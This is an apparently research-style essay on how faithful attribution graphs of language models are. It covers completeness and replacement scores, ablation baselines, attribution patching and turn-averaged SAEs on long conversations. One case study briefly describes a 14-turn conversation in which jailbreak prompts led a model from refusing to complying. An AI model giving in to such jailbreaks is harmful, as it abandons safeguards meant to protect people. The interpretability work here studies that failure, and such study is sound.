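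Software may contribute too. A program could include tokens and error nodes in the completeness average and give them an error share of zero because they have no inputs. This would raise the completeness of the six-node example from 0.80 to 0.86 without changing the graph. Ameisen and colleagues probably didn't do this, since their scores for the CLT would then imply that influence travels about one step on average, with hardly any of it passing through features. Completeness scores can be compared only between programs that treat these nodes the same way.

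An average score also hides differences between layers. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen3-8B-Base the same number of active features, the CLT left about 5% to 12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Their new method lowered the error in those middle layers by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The graph for a behaviour that depends on the middle layers may therefore be much less complete than the average suggests.

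Evidence on longer prompts is scarce. He et al. skipped prompts of more than 550 characters (perhaps 150 tokens) to keep tracing manageable. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* found that completeness and replacement scores both rose with length in conversations of two, four and six turns. Lindsey et al. list graphs for prompts of thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens as an open problem. They also leave open whether a few token positions would dominate such graphs.

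### What absolute values and shares hide

Both scores use absolute edge weights, so errors that cancel each other out still count in full, as in the earlier calculation with one attention head. On a long prompt with many small, unrelated errors, the scores can make a graph look much worse than it is.

The scores can also make a graph look better than it is, because they count feature contributions as explanation even when those contributions cancel out. If features contribute +49 and −49 to a target and an error node contributes +2, features supply 98% of the input by absolute value, but the target's value of 2 comes entirely from the error node.

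Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero rather than taking absolute values. Here, that would give features a share of 49/51, or 96%, which is hardly better. If the error node contributed −2 instead, this method would set its contribution to zero and give features a share of 100%.

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a circuit should be judged by how much of the behaviour depends on what the features omit. It cites experiments by Marks and colleagues in which removing error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those for attention and MLP layers did less damage. A score based on the share of gross input doesn't predict such differences.

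The scores also don't account for thresholds, because they are based on shares. In the earlier DAG example, the "say D" feature counts as 94% explained, although it would have been inactive without its error node.

Irrelevant text can also raise the scores on long prompts, because the scores are based on shares. Suppose an answer depends on one passage, and the target receives +5 from features there and +5 from error nodes. If we add pages of unrelated text that the transcoder reconstructs well, features on those pages might contribute +20 and −20. The target's value is still 10, and error nodes still supply half of it, but their share of the gross input falls from 5/10 to 5/50. Completeness for this target therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.90, although the graph explains the answer no better. Higher scores on longer prompts are thus weak evidence that those prompts are easier to explain.

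A single token can also distort the shares. GPT-2 has unusually large activations at the first token, so Lindsey and colleagues put an extra token before each prompt and left it out of the attribution.

### High scores without much explanation

Paths that avoid error nodes count equally toward the scores, whatever computation they represent. A chain of features that each carry the word "Copenhagen" to the next layer counts as explanation, and so does a direct edge from a token to the output. A long document contains many words the model could copy, so a graph could score close to 1 by tracing the answer to an earlier occurrence without showing why the model selected that word.

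Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph using all of the model's own MLP neurons as features has a replacement score of 1.0, although it is far too large to read. A replacement score is informative only alongside the number of nodes and some evidence that people can interpret them.

A higher replacement score also does not imply that the features imitate the model better on their own. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 so that replacing the model's MLP layers with them would change its predictions less. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the average replacement score fell too, from 0.723 to 0.705.

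Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar mismatch on Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear map to correct the output. The resulting model's token predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model with transcoders, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture isn't relevant to the model's behaviour. If so, some of the influence that the scores attribute to features or error nodes may not matter for the output.

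### Why the model attended to a position

Neither score has a term for unexplained attention, so an edge counts as explained even when the important question is why the model attended to that position. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model came to attend to it.

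Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to cover this step. Before a head converts them into weights, its attention scores are products of the residual streams at two positions:

s = x(q) · W · x(k)

Here q, the query, is the position that attends, k, the key, is the position it may attend to, and W is a matrix that belongs to the head. An SAE writes each residual stream as a sum of features, a bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair of components, and the terms add up to s. For a feature i at the query and a feature j at the key, with activations a and feature vectors v, the term is

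a(i) · a(j) · ( v(i) · W · v(j) )

A large positive term means this pair of features made the head attend more strongly to the key. To connect the terms to the graph, Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge.

In the "Sally" example, the relevant heads favoured names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. A test of this used negative steering on the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", only where these heads compute attention. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. In the question about World War II, the relevant heads favoured positions with "correct answer" features, which fills the gap in the original graph.

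In this extension, the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues place SAE features at every layer and connect only adjacent layers. This makes edges through MLP layers nonlinear, and they may hold only close to the original prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried two designs that keep transcoders or a similar replacement, but errors accumulated across layers and error nodes dominated the attributions.

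Reconstruction errors at both the query and the key affect attention scores. If features make up 80% of the gross contribution at each, only about 64% of the score comes from pairs of features.

The table shows the effect of longer prompts, assuming 100 active features at each position. The middle columns count pairs of features for one head. The last column gives the head's attention to a relevant position with a score of 5 when all other positions have a score of 0.

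| Other positions | Pairs for one query | Pairs for all queries | Attention to the relevant position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | 660,000 | 94% |
| 100 | 1 million | 52 million | 60% |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 5 billion | 13% |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 500 billion | 1.5% |

It is therefore impractical to explain every attention score on a long prompt, but an analyst may not need to. For one head and one edge between two positions, there are only 10,000 pairs, regardless of prompt length. Once the graph exists, the method can explain the most influential edges with modest effort if a few of them account for most of the influence. But if a thousand positions each contribute a little, someone has to examine a thousand lists of pairs or find a way to combine them.

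The last column shows a difficulty that more computing power wouldn't remove. The relevant position has the same score in every row, and so the same explanation in terms of features, but its share of attention falls from 94% to 1.5% as other positions compete with it. Kamath and colleagues' method explains the scores but not how this competition reduces the share. Scores for all positions are available in principle, but finding which positions drew attention away still takes manual inspection.

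## Testing the graph by intervening on the model

Completeness and replacement scores are computed from the graph itself, so they can't show whether the model works the way the graph depicts. To test that, researchers have to change something inside the model, run it, and compare the result with the graph's prediction. The usual intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a baseline value.

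Such experiments can test whether the graph's edges predict the effect of removing a feature, whether the local replacement model responds to changes as the original model does, and whether the nodes left after pruning are enough to produce the output without the discarded ones.

### Do edges predict effects?

Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by ablating every feature, one at a time. They measured how much each ablation changed the model's output distribution. A feature's influence on the output predicted this change better than the weight of its direct edge to the output, which did better than the feature's activation. They also measured how much each ablation changed the activations of later features. These changes had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence of one feature on another in the graph.

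Part of this agreement is automatic. The researchers computed the outputs of a few MLP layers without the feature, held them at those values, and ran the rest of the model with its original attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this experiment is almost bound to confirm a direct edge, because a direct edge is by definition the linear effect of one feature on another under fixed attention. The real test is whether longer chains hold up. If feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A should also weaken C.

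A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of effects. It would still be 0.72 if every effect were a tenth as large as predicted. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features far past zero to change the output. Reversing the sign of the "say _A" feature in the acronym prompt barely affected the logit for "DAG", and they saw an effect only at minus five times its original value. Small errors in weak edges can also add up without changing the ranking. If a graph overstates each of 200 weak effects by 0.005 logits, the total is off by one logit.

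Later tests on other models, including ablations by Mazur and colleagues in an image model, gave broadly similar results. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports that edge weights matched intervention effects less closely as conversations grew longer.

Predictions of an intervention's effect get much worse when they leave out indirect paths. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) compares gradient-based estimates for 1,600 attention heads with the exact effects of ablating them. When the calculation cut the gradient at every layer, the correlation was 0.36, and the 20 top-ranked heads had 48% of the effect of the true top 20. With the gradient intact, the figures were 0.84 and 92%. *reward-lens* (2026) reports an even weaker match in reward models, which score a language model's responses. In tests that each used one pair of responses, the direct contributions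 of 64 components to the score had rank correlations between −0.28 and 0.13 with the effects of patching them. Early layers had the largest effects when patched, but their direct contributions were unremarkable. Pruning the early links of long chains would therefore make influence a much worse predictor.

### Does the replacement model respond like the original?

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in both models and compared what happened downstream. They changed the residual stream at a single position, by adding a random direction, adding the direction to which a feature responds, or perturbing an earlier feature. Write d for the resulting change at some later layer of the original model and d̂ for the change in the local replacement model. Two measures compare them:

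cosine similarity = (d · d̂) / (|d| · |d̂|)

normalized error = |d − d̂|² / |d|²

The cosine similarity depends only on direction, while the normalized error also depends on length. One layer after the perturbation, the similarity was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.8 have an error of exactly 0.4. The replacement model gets the size of the change about right and its direction roughly right at that layer.

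Both measures got worse over the following layers. The direction deteriorated gradually, by similar amounts for CLTs of different sizes. The magnitude of the change could be very inaccurate, especially with larger CLTs. For example, if the similarity has fallen to 0.6 and the replacement model's change is three times as long as it should be, the normalized error is 1 + 9 − 3.6 = 6.4, whereas predicting no change would give an error of 1.

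Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixed normalization causes much of the error in size. When a perturbation lengthens the residual stream vector, the original model divides the vector by a larger number, which dampens the change, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number. In their tests, per-layer transcoders had comparable cosine similarities, and their normalized errors started lower but accumulated slightly faster in the largest versions.

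Despite this decay, interventions usually had the expected effects in the case studies, which were an easier test. The researchers usually perturbed whole groups of features, checked only whether effects went in the right direction, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. They describe this validation as very coarse.

The experiment shows that errors grow with depth. It doesn't test whether they grow with the number of positions, because each perturbation changed one position and both models kept their attention patterns fixed. But ablating thousands of discarded nodes on a long prompt is a much larger change than any of these perturbations, so tests of whole sets of nodes have to run in the original model.

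### Removing many nodes together

Two experiments test a pruned graph as a whole. The first keeps only the features in the graph and ablates everything else, including the reconstruction errors. The second ablates only the features that pruning discarded and leaves the reconstruction errors in place. If the output changes in the first experiment but not in the second, the graph's features can reproduce it only together with the reconstruction errors. Neuron graphs have no reconstruction errors, so the two experiments are the same for them.

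Researchers usually summarize the keep-only test as faithfulness. In the version Arora and colleagues use, m is a measure of the behaviour, such as the lead of one token over another:

faithfulness = ( m(graph only) − m(everything ablated) ) / ( m(full model) − m(everything ablated) )

If the correct token leads by 4 logits in the full model, by 3 with only the graph's nodes, and by 0 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 0.75.

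Ablating discarded nodes one at a time can hide a large loss. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the retained nodes favour neither. Two hundred discarded nodes each add 0.01 to the log-odds of the first answer. Together they add 2, which gives that answer a probability of 88%. In the last row of the table, half of the discarded nodes instead raise the log-odds and half lower them, and the 2 comes from the retained nodes.

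| Nodes removed | Log-odds | Probability | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 88.1% | 0 |
| One | 1.99 | 88.0% | 0.000005 |
| Twenty | 1.80 | 85.8% | 0.002 |
| All two hundred | 0 | 50.0% | 0.33 |
| All two hundred, half of them opposing | 2.00 | 88.1% | 0 |

The KL divergence is especially misleading for single ablations because it grows with the square of a small change. The divergences from 200 separate ablations add up to about 0.001, roughly a three-hundredth of the divergence from removing all the nodes together. Changes in log-odds do add up correctly here, but they may be lost to rounding. A common 16-bit number format can only represent logits between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, which is much larger than a change of 0.01.

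Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, found that replacing a single feature's activation often had no effect in CLTs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. On average, only 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had a measurable effect, so a ranking based on single replacements was no better than random beyond about the first 200 features. They attribute the lack of effect to redundancy among features and to other features compensating for the loss. Rounding might also contribute.

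They also ran keep-only tests on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". They chose the features using a gradient-based ranking and counted a feature separately at each position.

| Features kept | Llama, KL divergence | Llama, faithfulness | Gemma, KL divergence | Gemma, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
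| 50 | 1.33 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

It took about 4,000 randomly chosen active features to match the divergence of the best 100, so the ranking is far better than chance. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the vast majority of active features are causally irrelevant, but the best 100 recover only a third of Llama's preference and two fifths of Gemma's, and each doubling of their number recovers more. Much of the preference must depend on features further down the ranking or on whatever else the test removes. Low scores are not unusual in this field. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that in one study of SAE features, the circuits the researchers actually interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21.

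To keep weak features that matter in combination, Chen and colleagues re-rank features near the cut-off by synergy, the effect of two features together minus the sum of their separate effects. A feature for words beginning with J had positive synergy with one for given names and negative synergy with one for "Jacob". Re-ranking lowered Llama's divergence from 1.33 to 1.22 with 50 features but made no difference with 200. It would not help in the example with two hundred nodes, because any two of them together add exactly 0.02 to the log-odds, the sum of their separate effects, so their synergy is zero.

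Removing features can also leave the output unchanged because the reconstruction error still carries relevant information. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in initial experiments, ablating essentially all of the most active transcoder features on some prompts did not change the output. The paper attributes this partly to relevant information in the error term. A test that removes only discarded features could therefore make them look unimportant if the reconstruction errors carry the same information.

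Discarded features usually span many layers, which makes them hard to remove cleanly. Suppose discarded feature A causes discarded feature B, and B adds 0.5 to the log-odds. Switching off A already removes this 0.5, so an experiment that also subtracts B's original contribution removes it twice. Holding the MLP outputs at precomputed values avoids this double counting, but doing so at every layer leaves no knock-on effects to observe. Ameisen and colleagues' alternative, iterative patching, captures knock-on effects by recomputing the features layer by layer, but it can accumulate errors because it repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

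Any large ablation is likely to damage a model somewhat, so the result needs a comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit did better than all of its random sets. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, subtract the damage caused by ablating a random set with the same number and types of components. Neither control works for the discarded part of an attribution graph, because it typically makes up nine tenths of the nodes, which leaves too few others to form a comparison set of the same size.

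In a second comparison, Li and Subramani ablated circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, and measured the damage to other tasks as well. With one attribution method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Measuring an unrelated output after removing a graph's discarded nodes would similarly show whether the removal affects one answer or breaks the model in general.

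### What to put in place of a removed node

Ablating a node means setting its activation to some chosen value, and that choice determines what the experiment measures. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the prompt, 4 on average over a reference set of texts, and 1 on a version of the prompt with a different answer. Each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the log-odds.

| Baseline | New activation | Change in log-odds | What the change measures |
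|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −0.5 | Everything the neuron contributes |
| Mean | 4 | −0.1 | What sets this prompt apart from the reference texts |
| Resampled | 1 | −0.4 | What sets it apart from one particular alternative |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how strongly results depend on such choices by re-examining a well-known circuit in GPT-2 for sentences like the one about John and Mary. The original study had reported that the circuit alone recovered 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave systematically lower scores than replacing them with means. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version that best matched the original hypothesis. Ablating at every token position, rather than only at those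 outside the circuit, lowered the scores. Scores also varied between prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points.

Miller and colleagues then studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit should be clear. In one of them, an edge carries information about token positions. Resampling the edge preserves this information, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge seems unnecessary, but setting it to zero destroys the information and makes the edge essential. They conclude that the best circuit for a task is undefined until someone specifies the ablation method.

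Later work found the problem in some measurements but not in others. Li and Subramani's main conclusions held with both zero and mean ablation. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that faithfulness varied more with zero ablation. A comparison group of attention heads scored well when the researchers removed everything else, although removing the group itself did relatively little harm. According to the paper, such scores can reflect redundancy or the removal of components that interfere with the answer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that replacing activations with samples from the training data was a much harder test to pass than replacing them with their mean.

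The intervention also has to use the baseline that the prediction assumes. *FlyHack* (2026) tested attribution on a visual model whose connections follow those of a fly's brain. The effects of replacing connections by their mean had an average rank correlation of 0.872 with estimates designed for mean replacement, but only 0.126 with estimates designed for zero ablation. An edge in an attribution graph is proportional to the feature's full activation, so it predicts the effect of setting the feature to zero, and poor agreement with another baseline wouldn't prove the edge wrong.

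Zero is a fairly natural baseline for transcoder features, which are inactive on most tokens. Other baselines are harder to choose when contributions are diffuse. If the behaviour depends on the gloomy tone of a story, replacing each feature's activation with its average over other gloomy stories preserves the tone, so ablation seems to do nothing. Averaging over all kinds of text removes the tone. Resampling from a cheerful version of the story would be the most direct test, but two long texts rarely match token by token.

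### Estimating effects and bounding what was missed

Exact ablation of every node quickly becomes impractical on long prompts. In DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, a prompt of 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion neuron nodes, each of which would need its own run of the model. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For a node with activation n, the estimated effect on a measure L is

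estimate = ( n(other prompt) − n(this prompt) ) · ∂L/∂n

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways this estimate misses important nodes. The first occurs when an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one position. Small changes in the attention scores then have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if a larger change would redirect the head. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.

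The other failure arises when a node's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a node adds 1.00 directly and subtracts 0.90 through later layers, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect breaks the cancellation, so the node ranks higher.

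AtP* can still miss nodes, so Kramár and colleagues check for them by setting aside the top-ranked nodes and patching random groups of the rest. For each remaining node, they compare the average effect of groups that contain it with that of groups that don't. They then use a statistical test to put an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any single missed node.

This bound doesn't rule out diffuse contributions. If it guarantees that no missed node has an effect above 0.02, two hundred missed nodes could still have effects of 0.01 each. But the average effect of the same random groups can reveal the nodes' net contribution. If each group includes every node with a probability of 10%, the average group lowers the log-odds by 0.2, a tenth of the combined effect of 2. If half of the nodes have the opposite effect, the average is zero, but the effects of individual groups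 still vary with a standard deviation of about 0.04, which shows that the nodes have effects that cancel.

These calculations and the group-based estimate of Kramár and colleagues both assume that the nodes' effects add up. Redundant nodes violate this assumption, because removing random groups of twenty has no effect even though removing all two hundred does.

### When attention is free to move

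When attention is recomputed, as in normal use, an ablation can also change where heads attend. For example, a head that loses one of the repeated statements about Tuesday can shift its attention to the others. *GIM* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and warns that it makes both ablations and gradients underestimate the importance of sources that repeat the same information.

When attention is free to change, ablations can also reveal contributions for which the graph has no edges. The earlier head scores one relevant position 5 and 1,000 others 0, so the relevant position gets 12.9% of the head's attention. Suppose each irrelevant position would score 1 without some discarded feature that lowers its score. Removing one such feature lowers the relevant position's share by only 0.02 percentage points, but removing them all lowers it to 5.2%. With attention fixed, neither ablation changes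 the share.

An experiment with attention held fixed tests the effects shown in the graph. If attention is free to change, the experiment tests how much the behaviour depends on the discarded nodes, and the difference between the two results measures those nodes' effect through attention, after any self-repair.

### A way to measure the effect of prompt length

The following procedure is inferred from this evidence and is not an established protocol. It varies the prompt's length while keeping the question and the transcoders the same.

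1. Choose a question with two possible answers, such as whether a hotel guest would return, and a review of about 100 tokens that lets the model answer it. Use several such reviews.
2. Lengthen each review to about 300, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens in two ways. One version adds relevant text, such as further small complaints that point to the same answer. The other adds irrelevant text, such as a railway timetable. Vary where the original review appears, and record the log-odds of the answer at each length.
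3. Build every graph with the same pruning thresholds and report how many nodes remain. If the tool explores only a limited number of nodes, count the others as a separate kind of error.
4. For the output and the most influential features, report the gross error share, Σ |error edges| / Σ |all edges|, and the net error share, |Σ error edges| / |Σ all edges|. Irrelevant features that cancel each other lower the gross share but leave the net share unchanged.
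5. Set the discarded features to zero in the original model, once with attention fixed and once with attention free. Report the change in log-odds and the KL divergence. Repeat this with random tenths of the discarded set, and measure an unrelated output as a control.

Comparing the two kinds of added text separates the effect of length from the effect of the amount of evidence. If the number of retained nodes grows only when relevant text is added, influence spreads because the evidence is spread over more text. If it grows just as much when the timetable is added, length alone is enough to spread influence. If the errors' gross share stays stable while their net share falls, that would mean errors at different positions cancel, whereas a stable net share would point to an error common to many positions.

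Removing random tenths of the discarded set helps to interpret the effect of removing all of it. If removing the whole set lowers the log-odds by 2 and removing a random tenth lowers them by about 0.2, the set's contributions are diffuse and roughly additive. If removing a tenth does almost nothing but removing the whole set has a large effect, the discarded nodes are probably redundant with one another. If removing the whole set has no effect, the variation among the tenths helps to distinguish nodes that cancel each other out from nodes that don't matter for this answer.

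## Using turns and spans instead of single tokens

Pruning ranks a feature's nodes at different positions separately, so it can drop many weak contributions that matter together. A graph could instead have one node per feature for each conversation turn or other span of text, which would combine the contributions before the ranking. But the graph would no longer show which tokens the contributions came from, and their combined size would depend on the rule for combining them.

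The table applies three rules to invented contributions from a turn of 100 tokens.

| Contributions in the turn | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest single value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens at +0.02 | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 50 tokens at +0.02, 50 at −0.02 | 0 | 2 | 0.02 |
| One token at +0.5, the rest at 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If effects are additive, the signed sum predicts the effect of removing the feature from the whole turn. It also makes the turn in the second row look irrelevant, even though every token in it has an effect. The largest single value ignores diffuse contributions and ranks the one strong token first.

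### Features that describe a whole turn

Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson developed the turn-averaged SAEs mentioned earlier, which Anthropic presented in June 2026 as preliminary work. An SAE reconstructs activations rather than computing a layer's output, so its features can't replace the layer as a transcoder's can. They only describe the model's state at one point, and the original model still does all the computation between one set of features and the next.

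Der and colleagues average the residual stream over the n tokens of a turn, which is one message from the user or the assistant:

x̄ = (1/n) · Σ x(t)

They then trained SAEs to reconstruct x̄, using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and text from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 features, with about 128 active at a time. A turn of 200 tokens therefore has about 128 active features per layer instead of 25,600.

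Averaging activations over a whole turn can reveal a weak signal that runs through it. Suppose a gloomy tone adds 0.2 to every token's activation along some direction, while unrelated variation between tokens has a standard deviation of 1. The tone is hard to detect at any one token. If the variation is independent across tokens, averaging over 250 of them reduces its standard deviation to about 0.06, and the tone, still at 0.2, stands out. But a signal of 5 at a single token adds only 0.02 to the average, which is too little to detect.

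In one conversation from Anthropic's published comparison of per-token and turn-averaged features, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, and the assistant incorrectly answered 95. The strongest per-token features concerned arithmetic and digits, while a turn-averaged feature identified wrong answers to number puzzles. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to match a list of features to one of ten turns, it succeeded 95% of the time with per-token features but only 74% with turn-averaged ones, because specific words make a turn easy to identify. When asked which list described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged features in 77% of cases.

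That preference depends on how the researchers prompted the judge. When they supplied the first words of Sonnet's answer, a common way to enforce a format, its choices were no better than chance. A measure of text-embedding similarity also favoured turn-averaged features, though by a smaller margin.

Der and colleagues also trained a nested SAE that combines token-level and turn-level features. It is trained to reconstruct individual tokens, and an additional objective trains half of its features to reconstruct turn averages. Its error on individual tokens was only slightly higher than that of an ordinary per-token SAE (0.167 against 0.162).

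### Edges between turns

For attribution graphs, the researchers trained SAEs at layers 6, 11, 16 and 21. With 128 features per layer and turn, a conversation of ten turns has about 5,000 candidate nodes. If those turns contain 250 tokens in total, a graph with separate nodes for each token has 128,000. Using turns therefore reduces the number of candidate nodes by a factor of 25 and the number of possible edges by a factor of about 600.

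The edge from feature A in one turn to feature B in another is

W(A→B) = (1/n_A) · Σ a(t) · ( d_A · g(t) )

where n_A is the number of tokens in A's turn, a(t) is A's activation at token t, and d_A is the direction that A represents. The vector g(t) is a gradient. It estimates how a small change in the residual stream at token t would affect B's pre-activation, averaged over B's turn. A turn-averaged feature has the same activation at every token. For a per-token feature, a(t) varies, but the formula still combines all tokens of the turn into one edge.

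The formula combines contributions with their signs before the pruning algorithm takes absolute values. If a source turn of four tokens has an activation of 2, and d_A · g(t) is 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2, the average is 0.1 and the edge is 0.2. Averaging the absolute values instead would give an edge of 0.4.

Dividing by n_A makes the edge an average rather than a sum, so it doesn't depend on the turn's length, as Der and colleagues intended. But weak contributions spread over a long turn can still rank low. If each token in a 500-token turn contributes 0.01, the total is 5 and the edge is 0.01. If each token in a five-token turn contributes 0.2, the total is 1 and the edge is 0.2. The short turn's edge is twenty times as strong, although the turn contributes a fifth as much in total. A graph meant to preserve weak contributions spread over long turns would need to use the sum.

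### Two case studies

In the first case study, the system prompt had 12 paragraphs, each with a different instruction, such as showing every step in math problems. Each of eight user queries was meant to call on one paragraph. Der and colleagues calculated what share of the system prompt's attribution came from the relevant paragraph and compared it with the share for a neutral query. The table gives four results for turn-averaged SAEs.

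| Query | Relevant paragraph | Share with neutral query | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the assistant's name and creator | Identity | 20.2% | +1.8 |
| Expresses hopelessness | Crisis hotline | 6.2% | +1.0 |
| Asks for 347 × 28 | Show all steps | 6.2% | +0.8 |
| Asks about fish near coral reefs | Marine biology | 13.8% | +0.3 |

The share rose for all eight queries with all three types of SAE, by between 0.3 and 1.9 points. Such consistency is unlikely to be chance, but the changes are very small. Even for the multiplication query, the paragraph about mathematics accounted for only 7% of the attribution, less than the 8.3% it would get from an equal split, so someone who saw only that graph could not have identified the relevant instruction by its share.

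The small changes might mean that the model draws a little on every paragraph whatever the query, in which case influence really is diffuse. They might also mean that the graph mostly measures things common to all queries, such as the presence of a system prompt. Deleting one paragraph at a time and checking the response would help distinguish these explanations. The reported figures also cover only the intended paragraph for each query, so some other paragraph may have gained more.

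The second case study traces a 14-turn conversation in which the model went from refusing a request to complying, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Pruning at the usual thresholds left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, still far too many to read. The researchers then followed the strongest edges back from the nonsense by hand and grouped similar features.

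With turn-averaged SAEs, the path ran from a feature for repetitive text to one for jailbreak prompts, which try to override a model's safety rules, and then to features for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers in earlier turns. The per-token version had no feature for adversarial prompts, and its path led to features such as "JSON" and names of chemical compounds. The turn-averaged path is easier to believe, but it comes from one conversation and was chosen by hand. Its plausibility is also weak evidence that it shows the cause of the repetition, unless suppressing the jailbreak feature prevents the repetition.

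Pruning kept about 18% of the nodes and 1% of the edges here, whereas Ameisen and colleagues typically keep 10% and 0.2%. This is consistent with influence being more evenly spread, but the graphs differ in many other ways that could also explain it.

### What happened as conversations grew longer

Der and colleagues also measured how graphs change with conversation length. They used 300 conversations held out from the SAEs' training, 100 each with two, four and six turns. On unpruned graphs, the completeness and replacement scores both rose with length. The nested SAE had the highest scores at every length, followed by the per-token SAE and then the turn-averaged one.

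Agreement between edges and interventions moved in the opposite direction. For the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, the researchers added a unit vector in the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target feature, running 36,000 interventions in total. At least 95% of edge signs matched the sign of the effect in every graph, but the correlation between edge size and effect size fell as conversations grew longer. Per-token features had the best rank correlation and nested features the best linear correlation, while turn-averaged features did worse on both.

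The paper offers untested explanations for both trends. The scores might rise because longer conversations spread computation over more feature nodes, or because token embeddings account for a smaller share of the influence. Neither would be enough unless error nodes also lost influence for some other reason. Splitting the same influence among more features leaves both scores unchanged, and a smaller share for tokens would by itself lower the replacement score. Error nodes could lose influence if features on irrelevant text add large effects that cancel, as in the earlier example where completeness rose from 0.50 to 0.90.

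Der and colleagues suggest that the correlations fall because longer sequences accumulate more of the nonlinear effects that a gradient leaves out. Their method of comparing edges with interventions may also contribute. Suppose a push at every token of a turn raises the target by 1, whether the turn has 10 tokens or 100, and the source's activation is 2 in both. The edge formula gives 0.2 for the short turn and 0.02 for the long one, although the interventions have equal effects. Turn lengths have more chances to differ in conversations with more turns, so the correlation could fall even if the gradient were exact. Multiplying each edge by its turn's length, and each measured effect by the source's activation, would remove this distortion.

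A test of the 40 strongest edges, like the earlier tests of single features, shows little about the combined effect of thousands of weak edges.

### Do errors cancel within a turn?

The scores may also rise because independent reconstruction errors partly cancel, though this is only a conjecture. This would happen if a graph merged the errors of a whole turn into one node and combined their signed effects before taking absolute values to compute the scores.

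The node count of the 14-turn graph suggests that it merges errors this way. Fourteen turns with 128 features at each of four layers give 7,168 feature nodes. The other 71 nodes match the total expected from one error node per layer and turn (56), one input node per turn (14) and one output node.

The earlier calculation with one attention head shows how much this could matter. There, each token had a signal of 1 and an error with a standard deviation of 1.

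| How errors enter the graph | Error share, turn of 25 tokens | Error share, turn of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each token | 44% | 44% |
| Merged by turn, independent errors | 14% | 7% |
| Merged by turn, correlation of 0.1 | 23% | 21% |
| Merged by turn, identical errors | 44% | 44% |

Merging could therefore make a graph look much more complete without improving the SAE. If the errors cancel in the model, the higher score is more accurate.

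But cancellation within turns doesn't by itself explain why scores rose with the number of turns, because each turn still has its own error nodes, and six turns of 25 tokens have the same error share as two. It would explain the trend only if the conversations with more turns also had longer turns. One could test the conjecture by building two graphs of the same conversation with the same per-token SAE, one with an error node for each token and the other with an error node for each turn.

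### Why the trend may not carry over to token-level graphs

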